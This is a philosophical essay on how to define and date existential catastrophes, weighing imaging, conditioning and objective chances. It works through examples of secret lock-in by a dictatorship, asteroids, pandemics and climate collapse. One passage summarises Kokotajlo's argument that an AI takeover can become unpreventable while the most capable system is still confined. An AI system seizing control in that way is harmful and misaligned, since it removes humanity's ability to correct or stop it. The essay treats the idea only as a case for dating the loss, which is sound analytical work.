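An evidentialist can also accept definition 4.3. Under evidential decision theory, she evaluates her own options by conditioning on them, but the theory doesn't define "catastrophe". She can use imaging to decide which events are catastrophes, then condition on "we run the survey" to decide whether to run it. Here she will run it, because the survey raises expected value. In unusual cases her theory may recommend avoiding information, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

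She might also hope to get the causal verdict by conditioning alone. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent in Newcomb's problem already knows the beliefs and desires that caused both her choice and the prediction. She would then learn nothing more about the opaque box from her choice, and even evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. This argument, known as the tickle defense, works for the dictators' inner circle, who already know about the lock-in and would learn nothing from the documents, but it doesn't help ordinary citizens, who don't know about the lock-in.

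A method due to Brian Skyrms comes closer. The evaluator lists the hypotheses about matters that the event can't influence, conditions on the event separately under each hypothesis, and averages the results using her original probabilities for the hypotheses. For the documents, this gives

0.1 × E(V | D, lock-in) + 0.9 × E(V | D, no lock-in) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90

This is the same figure as with imaging, and the formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities. But someone still has to decide that the documents can't influence the lock-in, which is a causal judgment. The two methods also may not always agree. *The Faulty Signal Problem* compares Lewis's theory, which also relies on conditioning, with an imaging theory by Howard Sobel, and argues for Sobel's.

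*A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000) proves more generally that imaging on an event amounts to conditioning on some proposition that entails the event, given an extended notion of conditional probability. For instance, if the evaluator conditions on documents surfacing through a process that was equally likely to produce them with or without a lock-in, the probability of lock-in stays at 10%. An evidentialist can therefore reproduce the results of imaging, but to choose the right proposition she has to know what depends on what.

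### The chances inside imaging

Definition 4.3 uses both the evaluator's evidential probabilities and the chances that various futures would have if the event happened. These chances are the shares in the imaging rule. Her evidence determines how much weight to give each history, but for each history she also needs a fact about what would follow. Leitgeb points out that the result can be read as an expected chance, meaning an average of the possible chances weighted by how likely each is to be the true one.

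Conditioning needs no such facts, so evidential decision theory makes weaker metaphysical assumptions than causal decision theory. Gallow compares how much different causal theories assume in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. The earliest, by Robert Stalnaker and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assume that there is always a fact about exactly which outcome an act would have.

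Gallow shows what goes wrong without such a fact. Suppose I offer you a $1 bet on a coin toss for $100. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so each has a probability of zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero.

Lewis avoids this by assuming only that there is a fact about what the chances would be. The coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads, so the bet has an expected loss of $99.50. Sobel and James Joyce assume even less, allowing that the chances might be indeterminate too. Joyce requires only that the imaged probability of an outcome be at least the expected chance that it would occur, and at most 1 minus the expected chance that it wouldn't. Both expectations count only the cases in which there is a fact about these chances.

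The same bounds can apply to a takeover. Suppose expected value is now 90 units, and the future after a takeover would be worth 100 if humanity recovered and 0 if it didn't. The evaluator is 80% confident that the chance of recovery would be 1%. In the remaining 20% of cases, there is no fact about what the chance would be. The imaged probability of recovery is then at least 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% and at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 20.8%. Expected value after the takeover is therefore between 0.8 and 20.8 units, a loss of between 77% and 99%. At α = 50% the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but at α = 90% this is indeterminate, and more evidence about the regime may not settle it.

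## Using objective chances instead

Imaging stops bad news from counting as a catastrophe, but it still uses a particular evaluator's probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped to avoid both problems by using objective probabilities, which don't change when a comet is announced.

In the LessWrong thread on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a reader asked where these objective probabilities come from. Cotton-Barratt answered that this is a tricky problem with a large literature, and that they hadn't wanted to tie their definition to any one solution. His rough view was that you can get an objective probability by taking something like an average of the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. The reader thought this was garbage in, garbage out, and couldn't see how combining the opinions of imaginary people could produce anything objective.

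The proposal achieves what Cotton-Barratt wanted in the comet case. Hypothetical observers learn nothing when real astronomers make an announcement, so the average of their probabilities stays the same. But that average depends heavily on which observers we imagine. Suppose one in ten has seen the comet and puts the chance of impact at 95%, while the others haven't and put it at 1%. The average is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.4%. If nine in ten have seen it, the average is 85.6%. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that he would need an objective way to weight the possible observers, and said he hadn't worked the idea out well enough to be satisfied that it succeeds.

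His fallback was to drop the word "objective" and use the probabilities of his well-informed outside observer. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, would not call those probabilities chances. She counts a probability as objective only if it depends entirely on how the world is, and even a perfectly rational observer's credences depend partly on what that observer has seen.

### Comparing the chances at two times

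Greaves's definition 4.4 uses real chances. According to Greaves, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂ if

E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₂] > α × (E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₁ˣ])

where p₁ and p₂ are the objective chances at the two times, and p₁ˣ is the result of imaging the earlier chances on humanity's immediate and painless extinction. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the one that failed with evidential probabilities. It has a better prospect of working with chances because they can change without anyone noticing, and they don't disappear when everyone dies.

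Greaves's 2023 working paper prints the last term of the formula with the later time, but her explanation refers to the earlier one, which is presumably what she intends. The difference hardly matters if the two times are close together, but it can matter if they are far apart. Suppose humanity is on course for 1,000 good years, worth one unit each, but something goes wrong between year 600 and year 700, and it will now die out in year 820. The loss is 180 units. Extinction in year 600 would have lost 400 units, and 180 is 45% of that. Extinction in year 700 would have lost only 300 units, and 180 is 60% of that. If α = 50%, this was an existential catastrophe only if the formula uses the later time.

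The definition gives the right results in Secret lock-in. The takeover brings the chance of recovery close to zero because of the regime's technology, whether or not its subjects know about it. On the insider's figures, expected value falls from 80 units to 5. If documents proving the lock-in surface ten years later, expected value stays at 5, because the chance of recovery was already as low as it could go. The takeover is therefore a catastrophe and the discovery isn't. We need imaging only for the baseline, not to work out the loss. Forged documents that demoralized the resistance would still do harm, as they do under imaging, because they would actually lower the chance of recovery.

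Chances also help in the example of the faction that may secretly have the technology for permanent rule. Imaging on a takeover gave a loss of only about 8%, although 69% of the takeovers that would actually happen would be permanent. If the faction has the technology, its attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the future is worth 80 units before the attempt and 0 once it succeeds. If the faction doesn't have the technology, the future is worth 100 units before and after. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe only in the first case, and people who don't know which case they are in can say there is a 69% probability that they have just lived through one.

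### If the future is already settled

These results all depend on chances between 0 and 1, which may not exist. If physics is deterministic, the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens afterwards. The future that will actually happen then has a chance of 1 at every moment, and every other future has a chance of 0.

Suppose that physics is deterministic, and that the actual course of history includes a permanent dictatorship and is worth 5 units in total. Expected value is then 5 units on the day after the takeover, as it was on the day before and when the first humans appeared, so the left side of the inequality is always zero. As long as humanity's survival isn't worse than its extinction, no event, including extinction, is ever an existential catastrophe.

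Nobody knows whether physics is deterministic. In standard versions of quantum mechanics, measurement outcomes are random. Bohmian mechanics, a rival version that Emery describes, reproduces the same statistics with deterministic laws. If the definition used the chances of fundamental physics, whether humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe at all would depend on which version is true.

If physics is random, expected value can change, but perhaps not at the right times. Greaves says that determinism isn't the only problem with using microphysical chances, but doesn't list the others. One is probably that these chances would often have shifted long before the event we care about. For example, historians might consider a coup evenly balanced on the night before, even if the exact state of every plotter's brain and every rifle already made its success certain, barring an extremely unlikely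 quantum accident. Measured by microphysical chances, the coup itself would then remove almost no expected value. The loss would have come earlier, perhaps when a random event in a single atom changed the weather and, through a long series of accidents, brought the plotters together.

### Chances above the level of physics

Greaves therefore turns to macro-level chances, like the one-half chance of a coin toss. She thinks our best theories of politics may include such chances too, and that President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis could be about one of them.

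Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that a deterministic world contains no chances other than 0 and 1, because no other numbers can play the role there that a chance has to play. Part of this role is to guide belief. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, if you know the chance of an event, your credence in the event should match it, unless you also have information that bears on the event in some other way. Lewis thought that the past and the laws of nature never count as such information. But in a deterministic world, anyone who knew the entire past and all the laws could work out how a coin would land. Their credence should be 1 or 0, so the chance must be 1 or 0 as well.

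Schaffer also requires that anything with a positive chance be possible given the laws and the past, and that the laws and the past together determine the chances. Deterministic laws leave only one future possible, so these requirements lead to the same conclusion.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, replies with an example from genetics in which two pea plants are crossed. Each carries one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green, with round and yellow dominant. By Mendel's laws, the chance that a given offspring has round, green peas is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. In a deterministic world, the microscopic details of the crossing already settle what the peas will look like, so physics gives a chance of 1 or 0. Glynn thinks both answers are correct because chances are relative to a level of description, just as they are relative to a time. A horse's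 chance of winning can be 20% at noon and zero by one o'clock without anyone seeing a contradiction.

He restricts the Principal Principle to match. If you know that the genetic chance is 3/16, your credence should be 3/16 as long as the rest of your information is also at the level of genetics. A full microscopic description of the crossing doesn't qualify, because it provides evidence about the color of the peas beyond any evidence it provides about the genetic chance.

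Glynn also thinks it would be bizarre if genetic chances depended on tiny chances in physics. Suppose physics isn't quite deterministic, and a particular offspring will have round, green peas unless some extremely unlikely quantum event occurs. A different result is then possible, so Schaffer's requirement allows Mendel's laws to give the offspring a 13/16 chance of not having round, green peas. If the quantum event were impossible, that chance would have to be zero, although nothing that geneticists study would have changed. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, argue that if chances were useful in the other sciences only because fundamental physics is random, their usefulness would be strong evidence that it is random, and we have no such evidence.

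Schaffer could still say that 3/16 only measures our ignorance of the microscopic details. List and Pivato (2015) answer this objection in *Emergent Chance* with a mathematical model. In one example, the state of a system is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step, s doubles if it is at most ½, and otherwise becomes 2 − 2s. This rule is deterministic, so a system that starts at 1/7 must go to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, and then back to 2/7.

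We can also describe the system more coarsely, writing A when the number is at most ½ and B when it is larger. The same history becomes A, A, B, B, A. At this level, the past no longer determines the future. If the system starts in A, the next letter is A when the number is between 0 and ¼, and B when it is between ¼ and ½. These ranges are equally long, and the same pattern repeats at every step however long the record is, so it is natural to give each letter a chance of one half, as with a fair coin.

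List and Pivato also offer a way to tell chance from ignorance at any given level. If learning the complete history of the world up to now, described at that level, would change your probability for an event to 0 or 1, that probability reflected only ignorance. Before someone throws two dice, the probability of a double one is 1/36, and knowing everything that had happened at the gaming table wouldn't change it. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, your probability should still be 1/36, but it now reflects only ignorance, because the full history includes the result.

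This test explains why the takeover and the discovery count differently under definition 4.4. If the history at the chosen level includes the regime's technology, the citizen's 10% probability of lock-in is like his probability for dice that have already landed. A leak would reduce his ignorance without changing any chance. Whether an ordinary dictatorship will fall next year may be more like dice that haven't been thrown yet.

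The model shows that higher-level chances are possible, but not what they are. Other chances would be consistent with the sequences of As and Bs, and List and Pivato choose one half because of the symmetry between the letters. The fate of a dictatorship has no such symmetry, and no one can run experiments on it as Mendel did with 29,000 pea plants. So even if there is an objective chance that the regime will last forever, people may have little idea what that chance is.

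Emery thinks that explanations provide a stronger argument for these chances than predictions do, because rational credences could be enough for predictions. A gas that starts out in one half of an otherwise empty box spreads to fill the box, and we never see it all go back, although the laws of motion allow it to. Physicists explain why it doesn't by pointing out how improbable that would be. Our ignorance doesn't keep the gas spread out, so the probability in this explanation must be objective. But McCoy (2019) argues in *No Chances in a Deterministic World* that determinism and chance are incompatible, and that the probabilities used in the physics of gases are no reason to think otherwise.

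### Which level?

Even if macro-level chances exist, there are many levels above fundamental physics. Greaves mentions chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, and asks which level the definition should use and why. She doesn't give a case in which the choice changes the verdict, but one is easy to invent.

Suppose a laboratory accident releases a new virus. Before the accident, the future was worth 100 units, with extinction worth 0. The accident was so unlikely at every level that we can ignore its effect on that figure. An epidemiologist describes the outbreak by how easily the virus spreads, how many of the infected it kills and how often people meet. Outbreaks of this kind have a 95% chance of killing everyone.

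A political scientist adds that several governments have rehearsed for such an outbreak. There is a 40% chance that they will seal off enough islands in time for humanity to survive, and otherwise everyone will die. A molecular biologist finds a flaw in the virus's genes. Whatever governments do, there is a 98% chance that the virus will become harmless within weeks as it copies itself, and a 2% chance that it will kill everyone.

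| Description of the outbreak | Chance of extinction | Expected value after release | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology alone | 95% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemiology and politics | 60% | 40 | Yes | No |
| Molecular biology | 2% | 98 | No | No |

Glynn's account of levels removes part of the conflict. He places two sciences on different levels if the things one studies are made up of the things the other studies. Otherwise, both sciences describe the same level, each incompletely. His example is climate change, which nobody can explain properly without considering both industry and geology. Epidemiology and politics seem to be related in this way, so the 95% chance comes from an incomplete description and the 60% chance should replace it. But viruses and the people they infect are made of molecules, so the 60% and 2% chances belong to different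 levels, and on Glynn's view both can be correct.

The 2% figure is the better guide to action because it takes more into account. Handfield and Wilson think that a chance based on a finer description trumps one based on a coarser one, if you know both. Health officials who have read the virus's genome should use what they have learned. Similarly, Glynn finds it plausible that someone who knew everything about a deterministic world should follow the fundamental chances.

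But we can't define catastrophe by always using the finer description. We would then have to go on from molecules to particles, and if physics is deterministic, there would again be no catastrophes. There may not even be a finest description. List and Pivato prove that any random system could arise from a deterministic one at a finer level. For example, the finer level could consist of a book that already contains the system's entire history and a clock that shows which page the system has reached. They also prove the reverse, that any deterministic system could arise from a random one. Deterministic and random levels could therefore alternate forever, in which case it would make no sense to ask whether the world as a whole is deterministic.

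A description can also be too coarse. In Secret lock-in, Greaves assumes that the correct macro-level description includes the regime's AI technology and its consequences. A cruder description might mention only the size of the army and the mood of the people, and dictatorships that fit it might have a 90% chance of falling soon. Expected value after the takeover would then be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 units, a loss of about 9%, which is the same loss the ordinary citizen calculated from his limited evidence. To get the result Greaves wants, the description must be fine enough to include the technology but coarse enough to leave other things to chance.

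Handfield and Wilson think that context usually chooses for us. They write the chance of an event A as

P(A) = C₀(A | G)

where C₀ is the credence function of a reasonable person who has no evidence yet, and G combines some body of evidence with a theory of chance. Each choice of evidence gives a different set of chances. In ordinary conversation, they suggest, it is the evidence that people could have, and what counts as "could" varies with the context. Gamblers at a roulette table can't measure the speed of the ball precisely enough to predict where it will land, so they can truly say that red has a chance of nearly one half. Someone with a hidden camera and a fast computer might be in a different position.

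This gives a more precise version of Cotton-Barratt's well-informed observer, whose knowledge would supply the evidence in G. But it brings back the difficulty of deciding what evidence is "available" to Bostrom's ideally reasonable observer. Choosing a level in this way is much like choosing an evaluator.

### Why Greaves prefers evidence

Greaves sees three possible outcomes. Someone may find a good reason to treat one level as the right one for defining existential catastrophe. If there is no such reason, an event may be an existential catastrophe relative to one level but not another. The release of the virus would then be one at the level of epidemiology and politics, but not at the level of molecules. If neither option works, we could give up on macro-level chances and return to evidential probabilities. Greaves finds the first two options plausible at first sight but thinks both need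 more work. List and Pivato's theory fits the second option well, since they don't claim that any level is special, and they allow for levels that are neither finer nor coarser than each other.

She mildly prefers definition 4.3, which uses evidential probabilities and imaging, because she thinks making catastrophes relative to levels is "unhelpfully complicated." That is a weak reason by itself, since definition 4.3 makes catastrophes relative to an evaluator and a time, and also uses chances to work out what would follow from an event.

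A better reason, which Greaves doesn't give, is that determinism is less of a problem for definition 4.3. Suppose physics is deterministic, so each complete microscopic history in which the virus escapes has only one outcome. The evaluator doesn't know which of these histories would be actual. If she images on the escape and 60% of her probability ends up on histories in which everyone dies, expected value falls by 60%. Her uncertainty plays the role that chance plays in definition 4.4, and she can get this result without finding a privileged level.

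On the other hand, chances would suit anyone who wants the insider and the citizen to be disagreeing about a single fact, provided they can agree on a level. Greaves adds that readers might reasonably prefer chances if they mind the complication less than she does, or if they worry more about what she calls the "problem of old catastrophes." Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, and everyone has known this ever since. By 2023, an evaluator's evidence includes the takeover, so imaging on it changes nothing, and relative to that evidence the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe.

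Greaves suggests that the evaluator can still say the takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. This reply is unnecessary under Definition 4.4, which compares the chances just before the takeover with those just after it, because nothing people learn later can change either.

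## When the catastrophe happens

Suppose that greenhouse gas emissions cross a threshold in 2060, after which nothing can stop climate change from causing civilization to collapse in 2300 and never recover. One could date the existential catastrophe to 2060 or to 2300. The choice affects estimates of existential risk over a given period. For example, an estimate for this century would include this catastrophe only if it is dated to 2060.

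### The point of no return

Ord uses the earlier date, the point of no return. In passages from *The precipice* that Convergence Analysis quotes, he worries that our actions now could "all but lock in" a later climate disaster. His estimates for the next 100 years include a delayed catastrophe if its point of no return falls within that time. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains that "we should focus on the time of action" instead of the time when the harm arrives. He would date an asteroid catastrophe to the last moment when people could have launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or begun storing enough food to survive the impact.

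In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo applies the same convention to AI. He argues that it might be too late to prevent a takeover even while the most capable system is still confined, if nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers are about to build their own. He defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, though he allows that they might lose it gradually over several years.

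The date of the catastrophe therefore depends on what people can do. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. An asteroid 10 kilometers across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometer across, and is correspondingly harder to deflect. Since present methods can't deflect such an asteroid, the point of no return is the last chance to store food. Better rockets would move that point later.

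Humanity may also be able to save itself but unlikely to do so. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in 2045 unless a rocket leaves by 2035, and that the rocket would certainly work. Until 2031, there is a 90% chance that governments will launch it. Then they close the only agency that could build it, and the chance falls to 5%. If survival is worth 100 units and extinction 0, the closure reduces expected value from 90 units to 5, and missing the deadline removes the last 5. Under Ord's convention, the catastrophe happens in 2035, because humanity could have saved itself until then, even though most of the expected value was lost in 2031.

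New knowledge can also move the estimated date. Ord (2024) judges in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change is falling, partly because of progress in controlling emissions and partly because scientists better understand how sensitive the climate is. Lower emissions keep the world further from any threshold, whereas better understanding only improves the estimate of where a threshold might be, so the point of no return can seem to recede although nothing in the climate has changed.

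### Catastrophes everyone already knows about

If the probabilities are evidential, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on when it is judged. In Greaves's problem of old catastrophes, a permanent dictatorship that took over in 2010 causes no loss of expected value when judged by the evidence of 2023, because everyone already knows about the takeover.

Greaves replies that people can still judge the takeover by the evidence they had before it "occurred (or was determined to occur)."

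This works well if the takeover came as a surprise. But if the plotters spent years preparing in public, the evidence in December 2009 already pointed to a dictatorship, so the evaluator has to use evidence from an earlier date. The words in parentheses may be meant for such cases. But people in 2005 may have known nothing about the technology that would make the regime permanent, and may reasonably have expected any dictatorship to fall within a few years. To get the right verdict from their evidence, the evaluator has to ask them about a *permanent* takeover, and she knows to add that word only because of what people learned later.

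Her second reply is that philosophers of science face a similar problem and must have some solution to it. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if scientists are already certain of E, these probabilities are equal, so E can't support any hypothesis. As Eells explains, this seems to mean that known facts can't support a new theory. Yet a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit counts as strong evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein used the theory to explain it.

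Greaves thinks that whatever solves this problem of old evidence should have an equally good counterpart for old catastrophes, but whether it does depends on the solution. Garber developed the idea that scientists in such cases discover that the theory entails the old evidence. Howson argues that solutions like this can't work, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already contains a straightforward one. Even if Garber is right, his solution has no obvious counterpart here, because everyone has understood the lock-in's implications since 2010 and nobody is discovering them in 2023.

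Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, points out that Garber's approach concerns how people change their minds. A second puzzle remains even for a perfect reasoner, who can be sure of E and still count it among her reasons for believing H. This second puzzle is closer to the problem of old catastrophes, since the evaluator in 2023 isn't changing her mind either.

Eells suggested that something is evidence for a theory if it raised the theory's probability at some time in the past. Greaves similarly suggests going back to the evidence people had before the lock-in. Christensen objects to Eells's suggestion with the case of a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. Then he finds an antler, which can hardly make him any more certain. The two finds are equally good evidence, but only the droppings ever raised his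 confidence by much, and only because he found them first. This dependence on order is less of a problem when assessing catastrophes, because a war that breaks out in a world already ruined by a dictatorship does destroy less.

One could instead ask what someone would believe if they didn't know E. Christensen notes that there may be no definite answer, and that whatever kept the person from knowing E might also have made them irrational. For example, a person in 2023 who had not noticed thirteen years of world dictatorship would not be a good judge of humanity's prospects.

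Christensen's own solution is to compare the evidence with its absence. He measures support by

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)

where ¬E means that E is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem*, James Joyce also argued in 1999 that this measure helps with old evidence. To see why, compare it with the usual measure:

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(¬E) × [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)]

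As E becomes certain, P(¬E) shrinks to zero, and so does the usual measure. In one of Christensen's examples, someone has rolled a fair die out of sight. The probability of an odd number is 2/3 if the roll was low (1, 2 or 3) and 1/3 if it was high. If an observer is already 99% sure that the roll was low, the usual measure of how much a low roll supports an odd number is only about 0.003. Christensen's measure is 1/3, the same as when she had no idea how the die had landed.

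### Catastrophes people see coming

An event doesn't have to be certain for this problem to arise. Take the earlier example in which the future is worth 5 units after a takeover, 100 without one and 0 if humanity goes extinct, and let p be the probability of a takeover on the evidence available beforehand. Expected value is then 100 − 95p, and the takeover reduces it to 5. The fraction lost is

95 × (1 − p) / (100 − 95p)

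The loss of expected value is about 90% if the takeover's probability p was 50%, about 66% if p was 90%, and only about 16% if p was 99%. At α = 90%, the takeover stops being an existential catastrophe once p passes about 53%, and at α = 50%, once p passes about 95%. In the extreme case of a catastrophe that has already happened, p is 1 and the loss is zero.

Sometimes an earlier event accounts for the missing loss. If a rigged election made the takeover almost inevitable, it is reasonable to call the election the catastrophe. But people may also foresee a takeover because a spy has told them about a plot that was already well advanced. If we use imaging and judge each event by the evidence available just before it, neither the spy's report nor the takeover is an existential catastrophe, although the future is worth 5 units instead of 100. The report doesn't make the takeover any more likely,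 and once people have read it, they already expect the takeover.

The benefit of reducing the takeover's probability by one percentage point stays the same however likely the takeover is. Cutting the probability from 99% to 98% adds 0.95 units of expected value, as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. It would therefore be a mistake to stop worrying about the takeover because it no longer met the definition.

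### Comparing the event with its absence

Christensen's measure suggests a repair that Greaves doesn't consider. The evaluator images her probabilities once on the event and once on its absence, and compares the results. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

E(without C) − E(with C) > α × [E(without C) − E(X)]

where X is immediate extinction, as before. The takeover destroys 100 − 5 = 95 of 100 units, or 95%, however probable it was. Both sides of the original test have to change. If the evaluator changed only the left side, a takeover with a probability of 99% would seem to destroy 95 units out of an expected 5.95, about sixteen times as much as there was to lose.

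The repair works even when the event is certain. Conditioning on the absence of an event that is certain requires dividing by zero, and Christensen's measure is undefined for evidence with a probability of 1. Imaging avoids this problem by moving the probability of each history with a takeover to similar histories without one, so a person in 2023 can compare the actual world with one in which the coup of 2010 failed. She should also imagine the extinction happening in 2010, so that the right side measures what humanity had to lose then.

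Under this test, the judgment of a past event can become more accurate as people learn more about it. In the earlier example of a faction that may secretly have the technology for permanent rule, the estimated loss from a takeover is 10% on the evidence beforehand, 69% once the takeover has happened, and 100% if documents later prove the regime is locked in. The new evidence changes the estimate of the damage but not the date of the takeover.

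However, the repair can count the absence of an event as a catastrophe. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that friendly aliens will arrive this year and make the future a hundred times better. If they don't come, the future is worth 100 units instead of 10,000, so under the repair their absence destroys 99% of its value. On Greaves's test the loss is about 0.01%, because their arrival was so unlikely that it added very little to the future's expected value.

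One could avoid this result by excluding things that merely fail to happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a planet where life might have arisen but doesn't. They find it clearer to call this a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe than an existential catastrophe that lasts for billions of years. Greaves similarly suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement in space might be an existential eucatastrophe, while never founding one isn't an event. The aliens' failure to come would then not count as a catastrophe, although it presumably would if they set out for Earth and turned back.

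The repair can also count the same loss twice. Suppose people miss the last chance to launch a rocket in 2035 and the asteroid strikes in 2045. Preventing either event would have raised the future's value from 0 to 100 units, so the repair counts a loss of 100 units for each, although only 100 were lost in total. It can also miss a loss if a backup cause would have ruined the future anyway. Christensen's measure has the same weakness, since it gives the antler almost no weight once the droppings have made the man nearly certain about the deer.

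### An asteroid already on its way

Objective chances avoid the problem of old catastrophes, but they have a matching problem with disasters that became inevitable long ago. Suppose that a collision between two asteroids a million years ago happened to put one of them on course to hit the Earth in 2045. Astronomers discover it in 2030, and humanity can neither deflect it nor survive the impact. The objective chance of an impact has been close to 1 ever since the collision, so neither the discovery nor the impact removes much expected value. If the loss occurred at any particular time, it occurred at the collision, about 800,000 years before our species appeared.

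Even this date is doubtful. At the time of the collision, it was far from certain that anything like humans would evolve. If the chance was one in a thousand, a future worth 100 units had an expected value of only 0.1, so the collision could remove no more than that. Apart from the value of the years before 2045, expected value then stayed close to zero while people learned to farm and built cities, so it never reached 100 units and could not fall from there to 0. Greaves's definition 4.4 also measures the loss against humanity's immediate extinction, and it is unclear what that would mean before there were any humans.

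If people might be able to deflect the asteroid, calculating expected value from chances places the catastrophe within human history. Expected value rises as they learn to build suitable rockets, then falls if they cancel the program or miss the last launch. The loss then comes at Ord's point of no return, or somewhat earlier.

A defender of objective chances could reply that the definition should use a coarser level of description, at which impacts are random. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a 10-kilometer asteroid hitting the Earth in an average century is about one in 1.5 million. If this is the relevant chance, expected value was close to 100 units until the asteroid struck, and the impact in 2045 was the catastrophe.

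But astronomers can improve on the average figure, because they believe they have found all the near-Earth asteroids of this size and have plotted their paths. Ord therefore puts the risk for the next century at no more than a hundredth of that figure. Anyone deciding whether to launch a rocket would use the plotted paths. If the description leaves them out, missing the last launch in 2035 does almost no damage, because an impact was supposedly very unlikely anyway. The coarser description therefore gives the impact a sensible date, but only by leaving out the point of no return.

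A compromise that included the paths of known asteroids and treated the rest as random would be worse, because the chance of an impact would jump on the day astronomers found the asteroid, and their announcement would again be an existential catastrophe. An undetected comet may be just as certain to hit the Earth as a tracked asteroid, although treating impacts as random seems more natural for comets, because they come from the distant reaches of the solar system and are harder to detect.

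### Three cases and their dates

The table below compares the dates that different readings give for three disasters:

- **Secret lock-in:** A dictatorship takes over in 2030 with technology that makes its rule permanent, and documents reveal this in 2040.
- **Asteroid:** An ancient collision puts an asteroid on course for the Earth. Astronomers find it in 2030, nobody can stop it, and it strikes in 2045.
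- **Delayed climate collapse:** Emissions cross a threshold in 2060, scientists realize this in 2080, and civilization collapses in 2300.

For evidence with imaging, the table uses definition 4.3 and the evidence people had before they foresaw the disaster. More than one event can satisfy that definition. The actual outcome alone doesn't determine a single date either, because crossing the climate threshold and the later collapse both bring about the loss. The last column therefore gives the time when life either ends or first becomes much worse than it would otherwise have been.

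| Case | Change of credence | Evidence with imaging | Objective chance | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lock-in | 2040, when the documents surface | 2030, if the evaluator supposes a permanent takeover | 2030 | 2030 |
| Asteroid | 2030, when astronomers find it | Both the ancient collision and the impact in 2045 | The ancient collision, or 2045 if impacts count as random | 2045 |
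| Delayed climate collapse | 2080, when scientists realize what has happened | Both the crossing in 2060 and the collapse in 2300 | 2060, or earlier if the crossing was already almost certain | 2300 |

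## Which event brings the loss about

The dates in the table's last column depend only on what actually happens to humanity, as does Greaves's ex post definition (3.1 in her paper). It counts the value an event in fact destroys, so people can apply it without choosing an evaluator or a level of description.

Under this definition, we may be uncertain for centuries about which events count as existential catastrophes. Greaves doesn't think this makes the definition useless for planning. If a certain kind of takeover would probably ruin the future, preventing one still reduces existential risk. The phrase "brings about" is a bigger problem.

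### A kind act that ruins the future

In Greaves's example, someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly alters the rest of their day, and then other people's, until the next generation consists of different people. A century later, a permanent dictatorship takes over because of this. Suppose the future is then worth 5 units, but would have been worth 100 if the helper had walked on. Helping the stranger brought about a 95% loss of value, so it was an existential catastrophe under definition 3.1.

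Greaves calls this verdict "arguably a little strange" but thinks it may be right. Accepting it needn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing kind acts, since walking on is just as risky.

But accepting the verdict would make estimates of existential risk nearly useless, which Greaves doesn't mention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a permanent dictatorship will arise a century from now, depending on exactly who is alive by then. If the helper had walked on, other people would have existed, and the chance would again have been 10%. The probability that a dictatorship arises after she helps, but wouldn't have arisen otherwise, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. So helping this stranger has a 9% chance of being an existential catastrophe, and so does buying a newspaper or catching a later bus. The estimated risk from one afternoon of such acts would be nearly as high as the risk from a whole century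 of them.

One solution is to say that the kindness caused a catastrophe but was not itself one. This relies on what Greaves calls the intrinsicality requirement, which counts only what is part of the event itself. The requirement works for the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, since people who talk about the tsunami mean to include the deaths. It works less well for COVID-19, where the deaths are part of the pandemic but the educational and economic damage of the following years looks more like an after-effect. Arguably, that damage also matters to how great a catastrophe the pandemic was.

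As Greaves points out, the requirement would exclude the paradigm cases of existential catastrophe. Nearly all of the loss in these cases lies outside the event. If a comet kills 8 billion people, and 8 trillion more would otherwise have lived, the deaths account for only about a thousandth of the lives lost. A takeover might last a weekend and kill hardly anyone.

She also considers a narrower meaning of "brings about" that excludes chains of accidents like the one that began at the roadside. The loss might have to be robust, meaning that it would still have followed if the starting conditions had been slightly different, or it might have to be predictable. But she thinks anyone who adds either requirement might as well define existential catastrophe by expected value.

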